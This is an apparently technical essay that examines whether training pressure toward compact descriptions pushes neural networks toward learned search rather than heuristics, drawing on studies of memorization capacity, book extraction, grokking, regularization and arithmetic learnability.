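Storing the rule with its exceptions gets a lower (better) score than storing the rule alone whenever λ is below 1, and the two tie under full MDL. So a network that has memorized the exceptions shows only that λ is no higher than 1. Storing every answer scores about 11 times worse than storing the rule with its exceptions at every positive λ. A network that did this would be good evidence against compression pressure, unless the rule is much longer when encoded in the network's weights or gradient descent can't reach it.

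Repetition makes memorization even easier to justify. If every question appears six times, leaving the exceptions out of the model takes six times as many bits, but storing them takes no more than before. Storing them is better at any λ below 6, so a full MDL learner would store them.

### How much a network can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small transformers can store by training them on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information and no pattern to learn. They calculated the amount memorized as the total information in the strings minus the number of bits needed to write them down with the trained network's help. As they added strings, this amount rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

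Other experiments give lower figures. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), earlier work found 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a method modeled on that of Morris and colleagues and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. These are all amounts that models reached in training, so the true limit could be higher.

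Critics could argue that memorizing facts that appear only once is evidence against full MDL, but the argument counts all 16 bits of a 16-bit parameter toward the description, which is probably too many. Each parameter holds only about 3.5 bits of random data. If all 16 bits count, storing one arbitrary bit takes about 4.6 bits, and a fact that appears only once is worth memorizing only if λ is below about 0.22. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision to 32 bits, however, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored no additional data.

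### Gigabytes of storage and kilobytes of search

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. A 40-kilobyte search routine, which is generous compared with the 200-character maze routine, would take up 1/90,000 of that. At 0.8 bits per parameter, it would take up 1/20,000 of the model's capacity.

A bundle of heuristics 100 times as long as the search routine would need 4 megabytes, or about 0.1% of the larger capacity. So a large network doesn't need to use search to save space. This weakens Hubinger and colleagues' argument from limited capacity.

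Saving those 4 megabytes can still help the network, though. If its storage is full, the space saved can hold something else, however large the total is. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues use as an example was trained on 15 trillion tokens, far more text than it could store. Li also found signs that space is scarce. Across 93 open models, scores on a test of mostly obscure facts closely tracked the number of parameters. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved greatly at reasoning. Li concludes that better training can compress skills but not facts. How often a fact appears in the training data also matters, so lack of space may not be the whole explanation.

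The incentive to replace the 4-megabyte bundle with the search routine might be roughly 0.00002 bits per token. The replacement frees about 32 million bits, enough to store 3.5 million founding years. If each year comes up ten times in training, and storing it lowers the loss by 9 bits each time, the total gain is about 320 million bits over 15 trillion tokens. If search predicted the training data worse than the heuristics by more than 0.00002 bits per token, training would still favor the heuristics.

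This calculation assumes that saved space matters only because the network can store more facts in it. If Wentworth's argument about volumes of parameter space is right, the total size of the model doesn't matter, and the preference for a policy 32 million bits shorter would be overwhelming. Knowing that search takes up a tiny fraction of storage doesn't tell us which of these accounts is right.

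### Whole novels in the weights

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models for memorization of 200 books. They slid a window of 100 tokens through each book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if that probability was above 1 in 1,000. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

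However, most models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, only about 0.6% of passages sampled from the larger collection of nearly 200,000 books passed the test. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, found a similar contrast in commercial systems. They recovered 76.8% of the Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 by asking for a continuation, but most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

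A model can reproduce a short passage without having memorized it if the passage is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, checked for this by testing OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text it had never seen. The model reproduced 10-token continuations of this text about 24% as often as continuations of its training text, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was false. The 50-token tests on books are much more reliable. In similar checks on books published after the Llama models' training, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed.

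A novel is mostly incompressible. Grammar and plot make some words predictable, but no short rule generates the rest. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters. At one bit per character, roughly what a good language model needs for English prose, it would take about 34 kilobytes, nearly as much as the search routine. A network that memorizes a novel this long therefore has room for a search routine too, but there was no shorter way to store the novel.

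Famous books also appear many times in training data, at least in part. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, classified the passages that Pythia models could reproduce. Most had at least six duplicates in the training data, and even full MDL favors storing passages repeated like this. Other passages followed a template, such as a sequence of increasing numbers, and a model could produce these without having stored them. The smallest models handled such templates almost as well as the largest, as expected if they had learned the pattern. The remaining passages were rarer and fit none of the templates the study checked for. Their share of the total rose from 4.49% in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest.

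Repetition also gives gradient descent more chances to learn a passage, so this pattern is consistent with training favoring short descriptions but doesn't show that it does.

### Why rare examples can be worth memorizing

Memorizing examples that appear only once can also make a network more accurate on new data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers data made up of a few common groups and a great many rare ones, such as photographs of different bird species from different angles. If the training set contains only one photograph from a group, that isn't enough to determine whether the group is just common enough to come up again or so rare that it probably won't. Ignoring the photograph risks getting the whole group wrong, while memorizing its label barely reduces accuracy. The best learner therefore memorizes such examples, even though some of them won't help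 on new data.

Feldman works out a case with 50,000 possible items and 50,000 training examples, in which an item's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples appear exactly once. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum. With ten equally common labels, the optimal error rate is about 15%.

These results concern only labels, but Brown and colleagues describe problems in which every sufficiently accurate learner must encode nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including irrelevant details. A critic therefore can't treat memorization as a waste of bits without first showing that the network could have predicted equally well without it, although this work doesn't show that real networks memorize for this reason.

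Feldman's argument also covers some derivable content. A label may follow from a simple rule that is computationally too hard to find, and the learner then has to treat the label as if it were arbitrary.

### Removing the weights that recite

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate the weights used for memorized text from those used more generally. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upward when the weights change in a given direction. For one memorized passage, the loss is sharply curved in the directions that store it. But different passages use different directions, so each direction looks nearly flat when averaged over a lot of text, while directions that many kinds of text use remain curved.

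The researchers estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens and removed the flattest components from three layers of OLMo-2 7B. They then compared the edited model with the original:

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Math | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

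Removing the weights used for recitation also damaged arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning word for word, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

This might suggest that the model had memorized its sums, which would be the derivable content that the objection depends on. Merullo and colleagues mention that possibility but also suggest that the removed directions could contain precise structure for calculation. I find the second explanation at least as plausible, because average curvature reflects how much text uses a component, not how many bits it takes to describe. Most text contains no sums, so a compact and exact addition routine could have low average curvature. The results for facts fit this reading, since accuracy on the rarest kinds, such as the names of companies' CEOs, fell by as much as 78%, while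 accuracy on the most common kinds hardly changed.

### Facts a network could work out

A cleaner test uses facts that follow from other facts. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, trained small transformers on facts about invented people and asked questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" Each person had 17 randomly assigned relationships. With 10,000 people, identifying one takes 13.3 bits, so storing the 170,000 direct relationships takes about 2.3 million bits. Storing every two-step answer separately would take about 38 million bits.

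The researchers calculated how much information each method would require, then checked which best matched a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. Storing each relationship twice matched best. A feedforward network that looks up Bob's mother in one layer can't return to that layer to look up her boss, so it needs a second copy in a later layer. When the networks could write out the intermediate answer, one copy seemed to be enough. The evidence is indirect, and attempts to read the intermediate answer from the activations failed, but tests on new questions also suggested two copies.

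A program with loops could derive the second copy from the first, but a feedforward network may have to store both. Storing everything twice still takes only about an eighth as many bits as the full table, so these networks achieved most of the available compression.

Some very small networks got stuck memorizing each two-step answer separately, although combining facts would have fit the data better. Even a learner with no preference for short descriptions should therefore have combined them. Gradient descent evidently failed to reach the better solution, so this failure is not evidence about λ, even though it resembles the one the objection predicts.

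Speed is another reason to store derivable facts, as Ngo argued, and it matters more in a forward pass because the number of steps is limited. Morris and colleagues use 2¹⁰⁰ as an example of an answer that a model might calculate rather than memorize. Storing its 31 digits takes about 103 bits, while calculating them takes a series of multiplications. If the multiplications don't fit in one pass, only a stored answer will improve the network's predictions, and full MDL favors storing it once the question has come up more than once.

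Memorized answers therefore support the objection only if a short rule could have produced them within the network's limits, without fitting the data any worse. That excludes phone numbers, founding years and nearly all the text of novels. Sums of small numbers could qualify, but Nikankin and colleagues found that language models compute them mostly with heuristics, not stored answers. Nobody has measured how much of a large model's storage goes to answers that qualify, so for now the main support for the objection has to come from the heuristics.

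## The reply that compression pressure is only partial

A proponent of the compression argument can reply that training favors short descriptions only moderately. Training would then replace a lookup policy with something more compact but stop before reaching the shortest program. This is roughly the pattern in arithmetic, where language models' heuristics are much shorter than a table of sums but much longer than an addition program. On this view, partial pressure still favors search because search saves more bits than exact addition does.

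If "partial" means a low λ, this reply fails for addition, because the exact algorithm is both shorter and more accurate than the heuristics. The reply does better if training favors low values of some other quantity that usually, but not always, falls when a program gets shorter.

### What standard training penalizes

The training loss measures only how well the model fits the data. The usual extra penalty is weight decay, also called L2, which adds up the squares of all the weights. Another penalty, L1, adds up their absolute values and pushes many weights to zero. Both keep weights small, but a small number can take many bits to write down.

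Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, count those bits with a simple code. It writes each weight as a fraction, with one bit for the sign. A whole number with *d* binary digits takes 2*d* + 1 bits, because the code also has to mark where the number ends. Three weights show how far apart the two measures can be:

| Weight | As a fraction | Square (L2 penalty) | Length in the code |
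|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 0.01 | 13 bits |
| 0.02234 | 1,117/50,000 | 0.0005 | 57 bits |
| 127 | 127/1 | 16,129 | 19 bits |

Weight decay penalizes the second weight least, even though it takes the most bits to specify, and penalizes the third by far the most, even though it takes a third as many bits.

In principle, one small weight could hold an entire library, written as digits after a decimal point. Lan and colleagues doubt that gradient descent would find such a specific value, and real weights usually have only 16 or 32 bits. But a milder version did occur in a network that Abudy and colleagues evolved under an L2 penalty to predict strings such as aaabbb, with equal numbers of a's and b's. Its squared weights add up to 2.92, compared with 15.00 for a perfect network, but it takes 600 bits to describe, compared with 139 for the perfect one.

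Flatness is closer to description length. If a weight can move by 0.1 in either direction without raising the loss, one decimal place is enough to record it. If it can move by only 0.001, recording it takes two more decimal places, or about 6.6 more bits. A solution that is flat in many directions also fills a large volume of parameter space, which Wentworth's version of the compression argument relies on.

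Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, relates this volume to complexity. Near a solution, the settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss fill a volume that shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^*c* as ε shrinks, where *c* is the solution's learning coefficient. A parameter adds 1/2 to *c* if the loss rises with the square of its distance from the best value, 1/4 if the loss rises with the fourth power, and nothing if the parameter doesn't affect the loss.

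With *n* training examples, differences in average loss start to matter at about 1/*n*, so a solution's complexity in effect adds a penalty of *c* log₂ *n* bits. With a million examples, each ordinary parameter adds about 10 bits. An ideal Bayesian learner, which samples settings in proportion to how probable they make the data, adds this penalty to the bits of misfit at full weight, so in this code λ is 1 and the pressure is not partial.

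But the code length grows with the number of constrained parameters, and a short program can constrain many of them, as a search loop does in a feedforward network. The learning coefficient therefore probably reflects both a program's length and the number of steps it takes.

### Evidence for a simplicity bias

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) looked for a bias toward simple functions in a small neural network that takes 7 bits and returns one. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers set the network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time.

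To measure simplicity, they wrote each function's outputs as a string of 128 bits and estimated how far the string could be compressed. They took the method from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). It uses Lempel-Ziv compression, which breaks a string into words and stores each new word once. A function counts as simpler if its string needs fewer words.

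The number of functions with complexity *K* grows as 2^*K*, so a function picked uniformly at random is almost always complex. But the probability that the network computed any particular function fell as roughly 2^−*K*. The two effects cancelled, so the network was about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity.

Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by starting the network with more widely spread weights. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but complex ones dominated because there are so many of them. When the researchers trained both networks on half of the 128 inputs, the one with the weaker bias did much worse on the other half, at least when the target function was simple. In both cases, gradient descent found functions in roughly the proportions that random sampling predicts.

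These results count against the idea that the pressure is merely weak. Suppose the probability of a function of complexity *K* is proportional to 2^−α*K*. Then α corresponds to λ for a learner that samples functions instead of picking the best one. At α = 1, every level of complexity has the same total probability before training. At α = 0.9, functions of complexity 120 are together 1,024 times as likely as functions of complexity 20. Ordinary networks seem to have an α close to 1, and Mingard and colleagues argue that a slightly weaker bias would probably lead to severe overfitting.

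However, they measured the complexity of a function's outputs, and the compression argument is about programs. A short program can have outputs with no visible pattern. Suppose the inputs have 20 bits and the function returns the first bit of the input's SHA-256 hash. A program of perhaps 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits, can compute it, but Lempel-Ziv compression would find almost nothing to compress in the function's million outputs. A bias toward simple outputs would make a complicated policy less likely, even if a short search program produces it.

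Mingard and colleagues used another measure of complexity and found a similar pattern in networks that classify images. They think much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training algorithm introduces.

The strength of the bias also depends on how engineers build the network. Each neuron passes its total input through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the activation function to find the shape that made newly trained networks generalize best. For image classification, the learned functions were much like the standard ones and helped little. On 16 tabular datasets, and on tasks that required outputting a quantity, irregular activation functions worked better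 and led networks to learn more complex functions.

In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either was enough to determine the label. ReLU networks relied entirely on the digit, which is the simpler cue. Networks with a different activation function relied more on the photograph.

Teney and colleagues call a function complex if its output rises and falls a lot between training examples. This measures roughness and has no direct connection to program length. Still, if changing one component can change how strongly a network prefers simple functions, evidence from one architecture may not carry over to another.

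### Modular addition, where compression wins

On some small tasks, training finds an exact algorithm even after it has found a lookup policy. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more, so that 50 + 80 gives 17. There are 12,769 such pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It quickly got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

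The network had learned to add by rotation, using dials much like those that Kantamneni and Tegmark later found in language models. It turns a number *a* into the angles 2π*ka*/113 for *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It combines the angles for the two numbers, *a* and *b*, using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. It scores each possible answer *c* by adding cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) over the five values of *k*. For the right answer every cosine is 1, so if all five count equally, the score is 5.

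A single dial would barely distinguish the correct answer from some wrong ones. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. On the other four dials, the same answer scores −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418, so its total across all five is only about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything else reduced it by 70%.

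They also tracked the method through training. It began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before accuracy on new pairs improved. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the network lost its memorized answers and accuracy on new pairs jumped. The sum of the squared weights fell during both stages. Without weight decay or some other regularization, their networks never showed this jump in accuracy.

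The compression argument would predict this, because storing the 3,831 training sums takes about 26,000 bits, while the nine-character Python expression (a+b)%113 takes 72.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) give an explanation based on weight size. Raising the scores of right answers lowers the loss, but it usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. Training gradually shifts toward the more efficient circuit. A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows because it has to store each new example, while an exact algorithm handles new examples without changing and stays equally efficient. Above some critical dataset size, the exact algorithm is therefore more efficient. Performance on new examples improves late because the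 network learns the exact algorithm more slowly.

Varma and colleagues predicted two new effects from this account and then found both. A network that had grokked went back to memorizing when they trained it further on far fewer examples. A network trained on a dataset near the critical size improved late but reached only 83% accuracy on new examples. They regard a single critical size as an oversimplification.

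Their account also implies that the strength of weight decay doesn't affect the critical dataset size, because it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. Given enough data and time, even weak weight decay should lead to the exact algorithm. This is another reason to doubt that weak pressure explains why networks lack exact algorithms.

### What later work changed

Later experiments give mixed evidence on whether grokking requires weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular arithmetic with no weight decay, in networks whose weights grew during training, so shrinking weights can't be essential. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), by contrast, networks adding modulo 97 grokked only within a narrow range of regularization strengths, and too little or too much weight decay prevented it. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) maps 7,560 training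 runs on addition modulo 23. Networks memorized, grokked, learned the training data and then forgot it, or never fit it, depending on the learning rate and the weight decay.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, compared 384 configurations. Doubling the training data made grokking happen about four times sooner, doubling the weight decay about 1.6 times sooner, and doubling the network's width only 1.2 times sooner. These results don't necessarily contradict Varma and colleagues, who predicted which circuit eventually dominates. But training always stops at some point, so the strength of weight decay can determine which circuit a network has when it stops.

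Training doesn't reliably find the most compact exact method either. According to the review of earlier work in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer transformers use relatively few frequencies, but one-layer networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113.

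Teney and colleagues found that with activation functions learned for addition modulo 27, networks generalized about ten times sooner, and the delay essentially disappeared. Activation functions learned for this kind of task look somewhat like sine waves, which presumably makes rotation easier to build. How hard an algorithm is for a network to build therefore seems to depend on the components available to it.

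### Networks that start out perfect

If training penalized description length, a network that started with a short, perfect solution should keep it. Abudy and colleagues tested perfect networks for six formal languages in an evolutionary search, which repeatedly made random changes and kept the networks with better scores. The search replaced the perfect networks for all six languages, whether it used L1, L2, or no penalty beyond a cap on size. Under a minimum description length (MDL) penalty, the network it selected was never longer than the original and predicted new strings at most 2% worse than the theoretical optimum.

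The researchers also took perfect networks for three of the languages and trained them further with gradient descent. Description length changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimize it, and they tried only an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty and no penalty. All the networks drifted away from the perfect solution and did slightly worse on new strings.

In five of the six runs with an L1 or L2 penalty, the penalty reduced the size of the weights, but the network had a longer description and a worse fit to the training data than the original network. No value of λ can explain this, because the original network scored better on any weighting of the two.

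For strings like aaabbb, the description length rose from 274 bits to more than 5,500, but this increase is probably exaggerated. Gradient descent moves weights away from simple fractions, which adds digits, and rounding might remove many of those digits without doing any harm.

Lan and colleagues studied the same language in an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. They built a perfect one by hand and measured the loss at 2,601 points in a plane around it. The perfect network had the lowest loss of these points when the penalty was description length, but not when it was L1 or L2. The perfect network relies on large, simple weights such as 127. Even with the weakest L2 penalty they tried, the lowest loss near the perfect network was almost 900 times the lowest loss near their best trained network.

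That network was the best of 3,360 that Lan and colleagues trained with different settings. It was trained on strings with up to 21 a's and handled strings with up to 72. At 73, its count was far enough off that it began to accept strings with one b missing. The researchers conclude that such failures come from the training objective, not just from bad luck in training. But they could examine only small parts of parameter space, so a perfect network with small weights might exist elsewhere.

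### How much pressure would have been enough

Abudy and colleagues' figures show how large λ would have to be for the perfect network to win. For strings like aaabbb, the evolved networks compare with it as follows:

| Network | Description (bits) | Fit to training data (bits) | Break-even λ for the perfect network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 139 | 1,531.77 | – |
| Evolved with L1 | 460 | 1,498.12 | 0.10 |
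| Evolved with L2 | 600 | 1,514.66 | 0.04 |
| Evolved with no penalty | 430 | 1,488.17 | 0.15 |

The perfect network fits the training data 33.65 bits worse than the L1 network, but its description is 321 bits shorter. It therefore scores better when λ is above 33.65/321, or about 0.10.

This is only an illustration. The evolved networks were selected under other objectives, and a learner with λ = 0.2 might find a stronger rival, which would raise the break-even value. The values also depend on the sample, and with enough data the perfect network would fit better too.

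Even so, the highest break-even value for any evolved network in the six languages is about 0.16, so a description-length penalty at a sixth of its full MDL strength would have favored the perfect network over every evolved one. L1 and L2 evidently apply less pressure than that.

### Can search win where exact algorithms lose?

The partial-pressure reply needs a measure of complexity and a strength of pressure at which training favors search over heuristics but doesn't favor exact algorithms over heuristics. A low weight λ on program length doesn't meet this requirement, because it would still select exact addition.

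A better version of the reply could draw on Varma and colleagues' account. Memorization loses to an exact algorithm because it becomes less efficient with every new example, whereas a bundle of heuristics gets most new examples right and becomes less efficient only with the exceptions. If a task has few possible inputs, the exceptions may run out before the heuristics become less efficient than the exact algorithm. Varma and colleagues make a similar point about memorization, noting that in such a task, even training on every input may not make the exact algorithm more efficient than memorizing.

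There are 90,601 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 300, and heuristics that get 97% of them right leave about 2,700 exceptions. Recording which sums are exceptions takes about 17,600 bits and storing their answers takes about 25,100, for a total of about 42,700. If encoding exact addition in a network's weights takes over 42,700 bits more than encoding the heuristics, then the heuristics with stored exceptions are shorter, however many sums the training data contain. Mazes have no such limit, so new ones keep adding exceptions, and the heuristics and their exceptions eventually take more bits than a search routine, provided that the search can finish in the available steps.

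A network could therefore solve mazes by search and still add by heuristics, under the same pressure and the same measure. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that search does best where the details of a task vary enormously. But anyone who accepts this reply has to give up the simpler claim that training selects search because search is short, since an addition program is even shorter and the network might still not learn it. How often heuristics fail, and in how many different situations, would matter at least as much as program length.

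Researchers could test this version. It predicts that networks will switch to exact addition at some number length, because longer numbers create more exceptions. The evidence from small transformers is mixed. Qiu and colleagues' model for five-digit addition used an approximate rule for carrying, but Quirke, Neo and Barez verified that theirs used an exact method.

One could train networks on increasing numbers of mazes and look for a critical number at which they switch from heuristics to search. Varma and colleagues' experiments are a model for this, but they compared exact algorithms with memorization, which is much easier to beat than good heuristics.

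## The reply that training cannot reach the shortest solution

Another defense of the compression argument is that training can favor short programs without being able to reach the shortest one. If no series of small improvements leads to exact addition, a network will not learn it, however strongly training favors short programs.

### When half an algorithm earns nothing

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues use the term "reachability" for how hard it is for a base optimizer to find a given learned algorithm. Gradient descent can reach an algorithm if some path to it improves performance at nearly every step. It can't reach an excellent algorithm surrounded by bad ones unless it can escape local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. Hubinger and colleagues raised the worry that search in particular might be hard to reach, because much of a search procedure might have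 to be in place before it improved performance at all.

One example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A one-line program can do this, but a network that uses only 19 of the 20 bits in a string does no better than guessing, because the missing bit changes the answer half the time.

A heuristic is useful as soon as it is learned. The Llama3-8B neuron described earlier fires when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. If results from 0 to 300 are equally likely, narrowing the answer to 31 numbers saves about 3.3 bits on each problem where the neuron fires. A second neuron that detects the last digit saves another 3.3 bits, and each is useful without the other.

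Exact arithmetic lies between these cases, and addition differs a lot from multiplication. The table gives the chance that a network gets one middle digit right as it uses more pieces of the problem, assuming random digits. For addition, the pieces are the digit's own column and then the columns to its right, which determine the carry. For the product of two four-digit numbers, the pieces are the four digit products that contribute to the fourth digit from the right, assuming the network already has the correct carry.

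| Pieces used | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10.7% |
| One | 50% | 11.6% |
| Two | 95% | 14.5% |
| Three | 99.5% | 27% |
| Four | 99.95% | 100% |

For addition, the first two pieces bring most of the gain. For multiplication, a network with three of the four pieces still gets the digit wrong 73% of the time, because leaving out a product changes the digit unless that product ends in 0. The network also has to get the carry right, which depends on six more products.

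### Four-digit multiplication

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. The network wrote its answers starting from the units digit. After ordinary training on problems and answers, it got about 81% of individual digits right but fewer than 1% of whole answers. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 made no difference, and a 12-layer network with eight heads did no better. Greater size may still help, since the paper cites earlier work in which a 2-billion-parameter model reached 95%.

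They then trained the small network on the same problems with the working (partial products and running totals) written out between the problem and the answer. After each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens of the working, starting from the left, until only the problem and the answer remained. This network got 100% of the test problems right.

Its first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the products at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieves the ones it needs. Bai and colleagues could read from its activations a running total for each digit of the answer (the products in that column plus the carry). They could read it much less accurately from the network with ordinary training.

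The learning curves show that under ordinary training, the network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one almost immediately, and the third-lowest later, but never learned the four in between. Those four digits were then the only remaining source of error, so training was still adjusting the network to reduce their loss, but the loss stayed flat. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network was in a local optimum.

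To check this, they trained another network without written working but added a loss term that rewarded it for predicting the running total at each digit. It reached 99%. Unlike ordinary training, the extra term rewards progress on the total before the network gets the digit right.

Weak pressure toward compression can't explain the original failure. The successful networks had the same architecture and fit the training problems better, so pressure to fit the data should have been enough to favor them. Once the researchers provided a route to the solution, gradient descent reached it, and the first successful network kept its method after all the written working had been removed. But Bai and colleagues did not measure description lengths, so their results show that an obstacle exists, but not that it was blocking pressure toward compression.

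A smaller change, putting a space between digits, can also help. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers on a million four-digit products, again without written working. The best network trained with spaces got 89% of answers right, and two others got 80% and 78%. The only network trained without them got 1%. The networks with spaces learned the outermost digits first and worked inward, which fits the idea that digits that depend on more inputs are harder to learn.

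In these networks, the space before each digit holds the carry as an angle on a ring. For one middle digit, copying the activations at that space from another problem made the network answer as if it had the other problem's carry in up to 84% of cases. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help because without them the network has to use the same position to represent one digit and predict the next. They haven't ruled out that the spaces simply give it more room to compute. If so, the network fails without spaces partly because of limits on what it can express. Bai and colleagues' result is better evidence about what training can reach, because their network could do the task without extra positions.

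*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) formalizes the general problem by defining a task's globality as, roughly, the smallest number of input parts that together carry any information about the answer. Transformers trained from scratch have trouble when this number is high. Writing out intermediate steps can split a task into easier ones, but giving the model room to write is not enough if training provides no guidance about what to write.

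### A short network that training misses

Shaw and colleagues tested what happens when training explicitly penalizes description length. Their objective is a form of minimum description length (MDL) in which weights take few bits if they cluster around a small number of shared values. They used a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights to build a network that computes parity, then compared it with networks that started from random weights.

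| Starting weights | Objective | Weights (bits) | Misfit in training (bits) | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit only | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Fit and description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Fit and description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks got every training example right. The hand-built network's weights take about 1/3,200 as many bits as the weights of the network trained from a random start on the same objective. It also fits the data better, so its score is lower at every positive λ. Standard optimizers didn't find anything close to it.

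To see why, Shaw and colleagues studied a simpler two-layer network that only had to copy its input. In the hand-built version the weights formed several tight clusters, while in training the clusters merged into a single broad one. The researchers suggest trying other optimization methods or other codes for the weights.

This failure differs from the one Abudy and colleagues found, where perfect networks drifted away from their starting points because the objective itself favored worse networks. A better optimizer would only have found those worse networks sooner. Scoring the short solution on the training objective can distinguish the two failures. If it scores best and training misses it, the problem is the optimization. Applying this test to a language model's arithmetic would require building exact addition into the model's weights, which is much harder than building a parity network.

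Parity also makes it harder to separate the pressure toward short solutions from the obstacle to reaching them. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with low sensitivity on at least some inputs, meaning that flipping one bit of those inputs is unlikely to change the output. Parity has no such inputs, because flipping any bit always changes its output. Functions like this occupy a vanishingly small region of parameter space, even when the network can express them. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) had already shown that, on long inputs, slightly changing the weights that compute such functions usually gives a different function.

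This is a problem for Wentworth's argument from volumes of parameter space, because parity has a very short program but a tiny volume. If the preference for simplicity comes from volume, then training has no preference for parity that an obstacle could block. A proponent who claims that training favors the shortest solution but cannot reach it needs some other source of pressure, such as the explicit penalty that Shaw and colleagues used, and ordinary training has no such penalty.

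### Learning to search a graph

If a half-learned algorithm often does not improve performance during training, a half-learned search might not either. Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to search networks of points joined by one-way links in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. Given a start and a goal, the transformer had to name the next point on a path between them. The researchers could generate unlimited examples, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure.

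Performance depended heavily on the training examples. In randomly generated graphs, finding the goal usually required looking only one or two steps ahead, and transformers trained on these graphs did badly when they had to look further. The researchers then built a training set in which the required number of steps was spread evenly and simple shortcuts didn't work. A six-layer transformer trained on this set solved nearly every test problem on graphs of up to 41 points.

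The trained transformer works on all points at once. Each point starts with a record of its immediate neighbors. In each layer, each point can merge its record with that of a point it can already reach, so the set of reachable points can double. The transformer then moves to a neighbor from which the goal is reachable. This is a borderline case of learned search, because the transformer selects among options by whether they lead to the goal but never lists and compares whole paths.

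On larger graphs, whether a transformer learned the task depended on its random start. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers from 14 random starts for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell toward zero as the graphs grew. Wider transformers reached a mediocre solution sooner, but width had no clear effect on how much training they needed to find the right one. Transformers still struggled on larger graphs when they were allowed to write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backs up to try another. The researchers left open the possibility that much larger models, or a curriculum that starts with easy problems, might do better.

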